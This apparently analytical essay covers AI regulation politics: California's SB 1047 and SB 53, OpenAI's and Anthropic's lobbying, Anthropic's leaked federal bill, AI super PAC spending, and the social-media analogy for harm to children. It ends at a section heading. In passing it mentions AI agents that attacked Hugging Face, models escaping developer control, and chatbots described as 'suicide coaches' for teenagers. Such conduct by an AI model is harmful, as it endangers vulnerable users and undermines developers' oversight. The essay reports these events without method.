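Anthropic first told legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. They accepted many of its amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August, the company wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this and listed pros and cons to inform his decision (Anthropic, 2024).

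Amodei gave his account of this episode in his December post on X, which 凤凰网 translated. He thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and Anthropic did not yet count as large. All the large companies hated the bill. For several weeks he spent hours a day drafting alternative versions and talking to the other companies about their objections. He says they nearly softened, but found even the amended bill too strict. One investor made what Amodei calls extreme, mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. Amodei also phoned Newsom to repeat the company's support.

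He even read some public choice economics to see whether claims of regulatory capture had merit. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes essentially no sense. He dismisses their argument too quickly, given how much a law's thresholds and definitions can favour one company over another.

Amodei also blames safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill and unintentionally helping to build the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026, though nobody can test that claim. The veto fits his reading of the politics, but it also means that the amendments did not secure the neutrality they were meant to. Anthropic's letter is some evidence of sincerity, because the company was the only leading developer to lean towards a bill that would have bound it, but a plain request to sign the bill would have been stronger evidence.

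### SB 53 and OpenAI's letter

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, returned in 2025 with SB 53, the transparency law now in force. Anthropic endorsed it. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, remove contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause harm, so the attack on Hugging Face might not count as one.

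Amodei says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which was one of the inputs to the bill. He says the bill's author had to compromise to get a second large AI company to be at least neutral.

In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already agreed to work with CAISI and signed the code, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new. The company argued that a patchwork of state rules, drawn from some 1,000 bills then moving through legislatures, would slow innovation without improving safety, and that Chinese companies would ignore state laws anyway. It also asked California to spare small developers.

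The point about Chinese companies is weak, since a state law can reach those that sell to Californians just as a federal law can.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September. According to Politico, California and New York passed laws that largely reflect OpenAI's preferences, after substantial input from its lobbyists. Lehane told Politico that the company had particular success with the two governors, who worry about losing AI business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one interested party engineers his AI policy and called the suggestion "a slap in the face" to the people who worked on the laws.

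Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says OpenAI worked consistently to weaken SB 53 as well as SB 1047, and got New York's RAISE Act watered down by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to follow California. Calvin is not a neutral witness. Encode sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on it. (The company said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was behind its critics.)

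In spring 2026, OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that adds mandatory third-party audits to the transparency and reporting duties of the other two states. Calvin had expected the company to push for a version without audits, and he called its support a "deliberate reset". By September, OpenAI was asking California to toughen a law it had once fought (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Lehane attributes the company's new urgency to rapidly advancing capabilities, but he also told Politico that relatively strong state rules could help reverse the growing opposition to AI.

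### Washington or the states

Most of these fights were partly about who should make the rules. In 2025 the industry's allies tried several times to get Congress to block state AI laws, including through the annual defence bill. When those efforts stalled, Trump turned to an executive order. A leaked draft, published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Under the draft, the Federal Communications Commission would also consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

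In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration disliked. But an executive order cannot override a state law without Congress or a court, so SB 53 took effect a few weeks later as planned.

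Anthropic spent much of this period opposing preemption. Amodei says the company put substantial resources into fighting each attempt, and that this is partly why parts of the government have been so hostile to it. In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

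OpenAI went to the states instead. Lehane's "reverse federalism" means persuading enough large states to pass matching laws that they work as a national standard without Congress. He took the idea from data privacy, where lobbyists got near-identical laws through one state after another while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those state laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane says OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules this time.

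Calling for both state laws and federal preemption can be a consistent strategy. If ten states copy the same moderate law, a company has one set of duties to meet. If Congress then turns that law into a federal ceiling, no state can go further. Stan similarly argues that "who holds the pen" stays constant across OpenAI's apparently conflicting positions.

The level of government also determines how easily the rules can change. A state that finds its law too weak can amend it the next year. Once a federal law overrides state laws, only Congress can strengthen it, unless Congress has given an agency the power to do so. A company therefore has a reason to prefer such a law early, even a fairly demanding one, if it expects public opinion to turn against it, but a reason to avoid one if it expects AI to become much more dangerous and wants the rules to keep up.

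State legislation has threatened the industry less than talk of a patchwork suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state and foreign legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Federal proposals tend to be clearest about preempting state law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. In the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's June plan, Khan found that the plan specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods and assessors on which the rest of it depends.

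### Anthropic's leaked bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft as a confidential 37-page document last edited on 29 September. The findings section is empty, and many penalties are blank. The text does not name Anthropic, but the company has confirmed that the draft is its own.

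The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and includes a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The threatened harm would have to reach the same level as in the FRONTIER Act.

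| | Anthropic's public plan, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | An agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that register with Commerce and certify themselves | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Stopping a model | The government, for four kinds of risk | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
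| State laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

The draft leaves state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Hashim considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research improvements on the FRONTIER Act. But he thinks the draft overall makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, because it bars states and other federal agencies from suspending one.

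A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Suppose one evaluator charges $2 million and finds problems in half the models it tests, and another charges $1 million and finds problems in a tenth. Both comply because neither fee depends on the result, but most developers in a hurry would choose the second. If evaluators need a licence, the government can remove one that misses too many problems.

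Under the draft, a judge asked to block a model would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. If the draft had been law when Hugging Face was attacked, Commerce would have had to argue that another attack was imminent and would be far worse to get an order.

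Preemption would stop states from making their own rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The Commerce Department would not gain the power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so every improvement would have to go through Congress. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position a year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 and said that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances.

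Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft but conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his full reply (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*), he promised clearer room for states to set standards for evaluators and to regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. The damage threshold came from California law, and he said it was probably time to look at it again. He compared the draft's approach to court orders with the way the government deals with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and said the draft would leave the government's national security powers in place.

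Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, rejects the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He accepts that officials might abuse this power, and says the government already uses it haphazardly, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He suspects Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. That fear would be understandable given how the administration treated the company, but it is a poor basis for a lasting law.

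### Amodei's account

In his December post, Amodei takes responsibility for two mistakes. Anthropic should not have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clauses were too broad. He had not read the draft. By his account, some congressional offices had asked to see the company's June framework in legislative language, and he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious about the framework. The text was meant to be one part of a law written by many people. It left out his proposals on pacing because they were too new and the company was still working them out.

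Most of this is plausible. An unfinished draft with an empty findings section does look like one contribution among several. He says he read SB 1047 repeatedly, so his not having read this draft supports his claim that it was a quick job and not a serious attempt to pass a bill. But because he did not read it, he also cannot vouch for how the clauses got there.

The leaked draft contradicts his broader claim that Anthropic advocates in private exactly what it publishes. The June plan had the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, but the draft let them certify themselves. This could have happened without bad faith, because lawyers often leave something out when they turn principles into clauses. But the change made compliance easier for Anthropic, and the company noticed it only after the leak.

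He gives a better defence of the court order. He argues that an agency free to block models does not have to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving too much. He adds that an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to be more rigorous, so a rule that sounds lenient can be strict in practice. This may well be true of some agencies, though he names none. But the argument mainly supports having a judge review the decision, which could happen a week after Commerce suspends a model as well as before.

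### Campaign money

Leading the Future, the best-known super PAC in AI, wants a national framework that would override state laws. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million in 2025.

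Brockman's donation is his own money, not OpenAI's, so it does not commit the company. That separation can be convenient for the company. By the spring of 2026, Leading the Future had spent well over $1 million against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for the House, while OpenAI was presenting the act as a model for other states. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict bill would probably pay attention to both.

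On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says the aim was to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic would not have had to spend this money if it only wanted to look responsible, but the donation also buys influence over the rules the company will have to follow.

Super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent a combined $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, according to Politico. That is about $1.1 million a race, which is a lot for a state assembly seat. The most important state AI laws have come from California.

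The industry's election spending went badly in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. About 73% of their spending in those races went to losing campaigns ($74.7 million, compared with $28.3 million for winning ones). The PACs could still advertise a good overall record because they won every race that was never in doubt, as White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*. Backing a certain winner doesn't change the result, though it may give the donor access to the winner.

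Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, and so did the PACs' largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has an obvious interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans did badly in general, and many of the candidates would have lost even without AI money. Still, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping several Democrats, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the PACs were already changing tactics in October in response to a bipartisan backlash.

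The companies prepared for a Democratic Congress before the votes were counted. Meta moved to strengthen its ties with Democrats. Two days before the election, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI had been stockpiling proposals since August, including mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. OpenAI's response once a committee starts writing those limits will be a better test of its support than the announcement.

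### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic slowed its own development without waiting for a law. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, so that the company could work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

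Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A small effect is to be expected, because Anthropic's rivals lose no progress during the delay. Anthropic itself loses less than six weeks of progress, since its smaller-scale research continues.

The cost to Anthropic matters more than the two or three days when judging its sincerity. Starting a major model six weeks late is expensive when competitors release new ones every few months, and no law required the delay. It is probably less expensive than it sounds, though, if the research done in the meantime improves the eventual training run. Meta can point to a comparable sacrifice, since it says it delayed Muse by months, but it drew the opposite conclusion about the need for a law.

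Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei published the essay. A single day's trading cannot show why. Investors may have liked the prospect of rules that rivals would find harder to meet, thought better security was worth six weeks, or bought for unrelated reasons.

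## The comparison with social media

Amodei and Altman worry mostly about the harm the most powerful models could do to everyone, while Benioff's case for regulation starts with the harm ordinary chatbots do to children who use them. He bases his argument on the history of social media.

### From cigarettes to chatbots

Benioff first made a version of the argument at Davos in January 2018, before chatbots were an issue. He wanted the government to regulate social media "exactly the same way that you regulated the cigarette industry", as Bach reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes* (2018). He said both products were addictive and designers were working to make technology more so. Unlike cigarettes, social media had no minimum age or rules on promotion, according to NBC Boston's *Salesforce CEO*. He also thought regulation was normal for an industry,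 and that in finance or food it protects consumers and lets companies compete on equal terms (ITPro's *Salesforce chief says social media should be regulated like tobacco*).

When Benioff returned to Davos in January 2026, he spoke about AI. "These AI models became suicide coaches," he said of the previous year. He was referring to Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots (chatbots that people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship) and had featured on the television programme *60 Minutes*. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, had denied wrongdoing and agreed earlier that month to settle with several families, according to Briefly's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff calls out AI models as 'suicide coaches'*. According to Quartz, Benioff blamed harm around the world on social media having been "fully unregulated", and said that the same thing was now happening with AI.

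Benioff's proposed remedy was to reshape Section 230, the 1996 provision that stops US courts from treating online services as the publisher of other people's content. He said technology companies hate every regulation except Section 230, which they like because it means they are not responsible. He also asked his audience, "What's more important to us, growth or our kids?" *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he has criticised the provision since 2019 and has repeatedly called for its abolition.

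By September Benioff was much less specific. He told Herrera, for *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (2026), that companies must be responsible for their products "before people are hurt", but he declined to say whether governments should regulate them. He suggested product liability, the law that makes a carmaker pay when a car malfunctions. When asked about Huang's view that no new laws were necessary, he answered that "we already have regulations around the models" (ABC7 San Francisco, *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce*, 2026). In January he had told CNBC that "there has to be some regulation" (Cawley, *Salesforce CEO*, 2026). Both statements could be true if he only wants courts to apply existing liability law, but it is hard to read the September one as a call for new rules.

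Salesforce has business reasons for either position on AI regulation. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in October 2025, according to Audacy's *Salesforce CEO calls for AI regulation to prevent suicides*, and it invests in some AI companies. Morgan notes in *Why Did Marc Benioff Call LLMs ‘Suicide Coaches’?* that the company was aggressively selling AI agents at the time of the Davos remarks. Those agents are for businesses, so a rule on companion chatbots for children would cost Salesforce very little. Benioff's support for such a rule is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, although he has been making the argument for eight years.

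### Others who draw the parallel

Legislators had already made the comparison. At Altman's Senate hearing in May 2023, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and that it had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (Courthouse News). In his view, the failure had left children exposed to predators and toxic content online. Senators were also wary of voluntary rules because of what they called a "race to the bottom" among social-media companies such as Meta and TikTok, according to JURIST's *ChatGPT chief warns US Senate committee to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023).

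Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, said at Davos in 2024 that he wanted to test AI products "on societies and on children before we roll them out", and added, "We would've benefited from that with social media" (GZERO Media's *On AI regulation, governments must step up to protect our social fabric*). Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that his generation had been promised freedom and prosperity if governments left social media alone. "These promises have turned out to be lies," he said (transcript on openparliament.ca). He expected AI companies to repeat the pattern, including the lobbying.

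### What the argument claims

The comparison is an argument by analogy with three steps. Social media spread with few rules, harmed some of the children who used it, and was hard to regulate by the time legislators tried. AI shares the features that led to these problems. Governments should therefore make rules for AI early.

Calling social media "fully unregulated" is an exaggeration. Benioff himself said in 2018 that there was "some regulation". A federal law has restricted the collection of data from children under 13 since 1998, and in 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 to curb sex trafficking. But the United States lacked a federal rule on how platforms design their products for teenagers. This narrower claim makes the analogy stronger, because AI companies are also subject to many general laws but few rules written for their products.

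The claim that social media became hard to regulate is mostly right. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a children's online safety bill. But in the summer of 2026 Meta agreed with US states to change its platforms and pay $18 billion, so late regulation was possible through the courts. Kristin Bride, who has campaigned for reform since her teenage son died after severe cyberbullying on Snapchat, told Huamani and Ortutay for *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026) that the settlement made progress by "getting at what we've known for years". She then asked how anyone would address AI harms that nobody knows about yet.

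People can also draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that Section 230 had "created the conditions for the Internet to thrive" and helped make the United States a leader in it. Social media is only one precedent, and OpenAI's Lehane prefers to compare AI to electricity. That is an odd comparison for a critic of state laws to make, because building codes cover nearly all the wiring in American houses.

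A general resemblance between AI and social media doesn't prove much, because there are many other precedents to choose from. A more useful comparison would establish which features of social media caused problems, whether AI has them, and what rule each one would justify.

### Engagement and advertising

Benioff's 2018 complaint was about design. A social-media company that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to make its feed hard to put down. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024) argues that AI shares five attributes through which social media harmed society, beginning with advertising. The essay says all five can do good as well as harm, and calls for limits on how companies use the technology.

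How far AI companies share the incentive depends on how they make money. If a chatbot costs its developer one cent per message, each additional message from a subscriber paying a flat $20 a month reduces profit by one cent, while each additional message supported by advertisements that bring in two cents adds one cent.

| Messages a month | Profit from a $20 subscription | Profit from advertisements |
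|---|---|---|
| 500 | $15 | $5 |
| 3,000 | −$10 | $30 |

Heavy users are the least profitable customers under a subscription but the most profitable under advertising. The figures are invented, but they show why OpenAI's decision to start testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 matters to the comparison with social media. A subscription does not remove the problem, because the company still wants people to renew, and makers of companion chatbots are selling the attachment itself.

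This similarity is real, and it supports duties on design and limits on advertising to minors, but it does not support rules for every chatbot equally. A company that sells a homework tool to schools has little reason to keep children talking late at night. OpenAI's accounts for teenagers, introduced in August 2026, ban romantic chats and any implication that the chatbot has feelings for the user, which suggests that the company regards these as risks of the design.

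### Children as early users

Children took up both social media and AI before anyone knew the effects. The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers had used AI chatbots, and about 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. Companies sell AI toys for children as young as two. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Huamani and Ortutay that with social media "we had it all backwards", releasing a product to a whole population and checking for harm afterwards.

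AI companies have been quicker to add protections. Meta launched teen accounts on Instagram in 2024, twelve years after buying the platform. OpenAI added protections for teenagers a little under four years after launching ChatGPT. That is still most of the time a student spends in secondary school, and a majority of teenagers were already using chatbots by then.

The similarity to social media supports testing products for children before release, as Bremmer proposed, and collecting data from the start. It is a weaker reason for a ban, because nobody can tell what children would lose under one while the effects are unknown, and AI's benefits are easier to see than social media's. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, points out that teenagers use chatbots for tutoring and legitimate homework help, so a two-hour limit or a night-time curfew makes less sense than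 it does for Instagram. Looking things up and getting help with schoolwork are the most common uses in the Pew survey.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, goes further, arguing that many of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills merely copy ineffective social-media measures, including age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Limiting safeguards to documented harms is sensible if the evidence already exists, but otherwise it means waiting for that evidence, which Suskind objects to.

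Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, considers AI a much bigger threat to children than social media. He worries about children becoming attached to chatbots and letting chatbots think for them. Neither worry depends on AI resembling social media, which teenagers don't usually use to write essays.

### Network effects

A social network becomes more valuable to each person as more of their friends join. A 13-year-old who is the only one to stay off it may avoid the harm but also miss party invitations, so many parents give in even if all of them would prefer that no child in the class had an account. That is a good reason for a common age limit, because only a rule for everybody lets a child stay off without being left out.

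One of the best arguments for keeping all young teenagers off social media is that a child who stays off alone may lose friends. That argument does not apply to AI, because a child whose friends all use chatbots can usually go without one and keep those friends. The child may still be tempted to use one when classmates finish their homework faster. But a household can decide for itself more easily than with social media, which favours parental controls.

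Chatbots can also keep users by remembering their conversations. A chatbot that remembers two years of them is harder to leave than a new one, especially if the user thinks of it as a friend. A right to take that history to a competitor would make switching easier. Facebook once proposed something similar for social media, but its own tool let people export their photos and posts without the lists of friends that tie them to a network.

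### Machine-made content and private conversation

Other users write most of what a child sees on social media, while a chatbot's answers come from a system its developer built. Bizcommunity's *Salesforce CEO calls for AI regulation following suicide coaches deaths* quotes Section 230 as covering information from "another information content provider". Benioff assumes that the provision protects both social media and chatbots, but it is at least doubtful that a chatbot's own words qualify. If they don't, a court can hold an AI company responsible without Congress changing the law.

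The difference also makes it easier to justify a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A platform that fears lawsuits may delete millions of lawful posts, restricting its users' speech. A developer that makes its chatbot more careful is restricting its own product. Users can still lose useful answers, for example if the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide at all with a teenager who needs to talk about it.

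Social media feeds are also easier for outsiders to observe than chatbot conversations. Parents and researchers can look at public posts without any special arrangement. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, recruited some 1,800 people to share their Facebook feeds automatically, which let it see which advertisements Facebook was showing to whom. Usually only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot. In October 2025, according to Enterprise AI World's *Calls for AI Regulation are Heard at the World Economic Forum*, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a number no outsider could have calculated.

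That supports a duty to report such figures and to give approved researchers access, with protection for the people in the data. Copying rules about taking down posts would not help, because a private chat has no posts. It also has no bullies or strangers, so a child who talks only to a machine does not face some of the worst dangers of social media, including the cyberbullying that Bride's son suffered.

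### How many companies to supervise

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that only a few companies could train the largest models and that oversight should focus on them, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*). Social media is also concentrated, with Meta, TikTok and YouTube taking much of teenagers' attention. In both industries, a regulator could reach most users through a few firms.

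But a toymaker or a two-person start-up can sell a companion chatbot built on someone else's model. A law that binds only frontier developers would not cover the seller who gives the chatbot its flirtatious personality, while one that binds only sellers would put no duty on the company best able to change the model. The number of firms is therefore a reason to put duties on both when the aim is to protect children, though Altman's point is enough for rules on training frontier models.

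### Weapons and loss of control

These features have little to do with biological weapons or runaway agents. Social media harms people gradually, through ordinary use, and in large enough numbers for researchers to study. If a rule turns out too weak, legislators can strengthen it. An engineered epidemic might happen only once, and most of its victims would never have used the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no audience to keep engaged, and an age limit would not have stopped them. Benioff seems to accept this distinction, since in September he repeated the comparison with social media while dismissing concerns that AI could wipe out humanity.

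Executives who worry about catastrophes choose precedents other than social media. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, and Altman has proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In both industries a single failure can kill many people, so the state inspects before anything goes wrong. These precedents are also imperfect. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and AI models, unlike aircraft, can be downloaded.

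The choice of precedent also determines where the burden of regulation falls. The comparison with social media places it on consumer chatbots, while the comparison with aviation places it on the few companies that train frontier models, including Amodei's.

The senators' distrust of voluntary promises is one part of the social-media comparison that also applies to catastrophic risks, because the companies are in the same race whether the danger is a flirtatious chatbot or a stolen model.

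### When Facebook asked for rules

Social media also provides a precedent for executives asking to be regulated. On 30 March 2019, Zuckerberg called for "a more active role for governments and regulators" in an article for *The Washington Post*, which the *Los Angeles Times* also ran as *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas* (2019). He agreed with lawmakers that Facebook had too much power over speech, and called for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability. He suggested that independent bodies could set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them, and that more countries could adopt privacy rules like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), preferably as one global framework rather than a different law in each country and state.

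Facebook had long resisted regulation before its chief called for governments to take a "more active" role in regulating the internet. The news report *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019) described the change as "an apparent bid to help steer the debate".

Facebook then spent $41.7 million in 2021 on ads calling for updated internet regulation. Walsh's *Internet Regulation* put total ad spending on the subject that year at $43 million. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* found 56 examples of Facebook sponsoring Washington newsletters in the run-up to a congressional hearing. One think-tank researcher told The Markup that she had seen the message on a key-copying machine in a supermarket (*What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?*, 2021). The ads said that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet regulations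 in 1996. The Internet Governance Project called this false because the 1996 law reformed telecommunications.

Zuckerberg made his most detailed proposal at the hearing on 25 March 2021. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (Zuckerberg, 2021), he asked Congress to make Section 230's protection for certain unlawful content conditional. To keep it, a platform would have to show that it had adequate systems for finding and removing the content, but it would not be liable if it missed a particular item. A third party would define "adequate" in proportion to the platform's size. For example, a platform that removed 95% of illegal posts under an approved system would keep its immunity for the other 5%.

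The digital-rights group EFF called this a plea for rules that only Facebook and perhaps a few other dominant services could meet. It also objected that most of the hate and misinformation mentioned in Zuckerberg's own testimony was lawful speech, so a rule about unlawful content would not have covered it. The Markup reviewed Facebook's wider list of proposals, from publishing moderation standards to letting users appeal, and found that the company already did most of what it proposed. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, such a law would raise rivals' costs and leave Facebook's almost unchanged.

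Facebook's omissions matter more for the comparison with AI. Zuckerberg did not mention children in the 2019 article or the 2021 testimony. Facebook's fact sheet, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, listed child exploitation and bullying as content to combat, but called for Congress to recognise "the value of personalized advertising". Facebook also opposed any mandate on product design, which campaigners for teenagers now want regulated. Congress could have passed everything on the list without changing the feed. This is relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of severe risks, which also leave out most everyday harms.

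### Why nothing passed

Congress did not adopt the Section 230 proposal and has not passed a general privacy law. Legislators from both parties criticized Facebook's motives. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, said that rolling it back would cement Facebook's dominance. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, said that large technology companies only want reform "when it bolsters their power at the expense of competitors".

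Mark Warner told The Markup that Facebook knew exactly how to get a bill passed, yet its engagement was limited and it kept sponsoring groups that undermined regulation. The Markup reported that Facebook spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020. According to Brookings' *History repeats itself with Big Tech's misleading advertising*, Facebook founded and funded one such group, the American Edge Project, whose ads showed small-business owners warning Congress not to weaken American technology, without mentioning Facebook. Quartz had also reported that Facebook privately lobbied against the Honest Ads Act, a bill on political advertising that it publicly supported.

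A company can want rules on content and oppose an antitrust bill, such as the one American Edge targeted, without contradicting itself. Facebook's conduct on the Honest Ads Act is harder to excuse, because it was reportedly working against something it said it wanted. Microsoft's record shows what a company can do when it wants a law. It supported rules on facial recognition, and its home state of Washington passed them in 2020 in a bill sponsored by a legislator who worked for Microsoft.

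Zuckerberg explained the difficulty of reform differently, telling Congress that people wanted to change Section 230 "sometimes for contradictory reasons". The reasons did conflict, since many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more content, while legislators in 18 states introduced bills in 2021 to punish platforms for removing political content. Axios' *Zuckerberg suggests how to tweak tech's liability shield* (2021) predicted that smaller companies were also likely to resist any change. When The Markup asked Facebook about the proposals, a spokesperson replied that the company regularly worked with outside experts on its own standards, but did not explain why so few of the proposals had become law.

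Both accounts are probably right, since a divided Congress was unlikely to act and Facebook did little to help. Congress is less divided on children and AI. Senate subcommittees have passed bills on chatbots, youth privacy and AI toys with support from both parties, though these are still far from becoming law. OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed particular state bills that then became law, a kind of support that Warner found missing at Facebook.

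Zuckerberg no longer argues for early rules. In 2019 he wrote that people "shouldn't have to rely on individual companies addressing these issues by themselves", but in September 2026 he wrote that AI labs have a natural incentive to make their products safe.

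## The evidence of harm to minors

The comparison between AI and social media depends on the claim that social media harmed children. Researchers have studied that claim for about twenty years, but most of their best experiments used adults. Chatbots have been popular for only four years, and there is much less research on how they affect minors.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They matched the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with students' answers to a national health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same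 period at colleges that did not have it yet. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession.

Students' mental health got worse by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. An effect of 0.1 is small for any one person, moving someone in the middle of a group of 100 down about four places. In a large population, though, it can push many people past the threshold for depression. If 25% of a million teenagers score badly enough to count as depressed and everyone's score gets worse by 0.1 standard deviations, the share rises to about 28%, or some 33,000 more teenagers.

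Braghieri and colleagues estimated that depression rose by two percentage points, from a base of 25%. That is about a fifth of the harm that losing a job does to mental health. The effect was larger for students with more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. This suggests that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. The economists found no significant evidence that time wasted online caused the effect.

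They also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure depends on strong assumptions and is much less secure than the main result. Most college students are adults, and Facebook in 2005 had no news pages or endless feed of short videos. A 13-year-old on Instagram today might be affected more, or differently.

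### Paying people to log off

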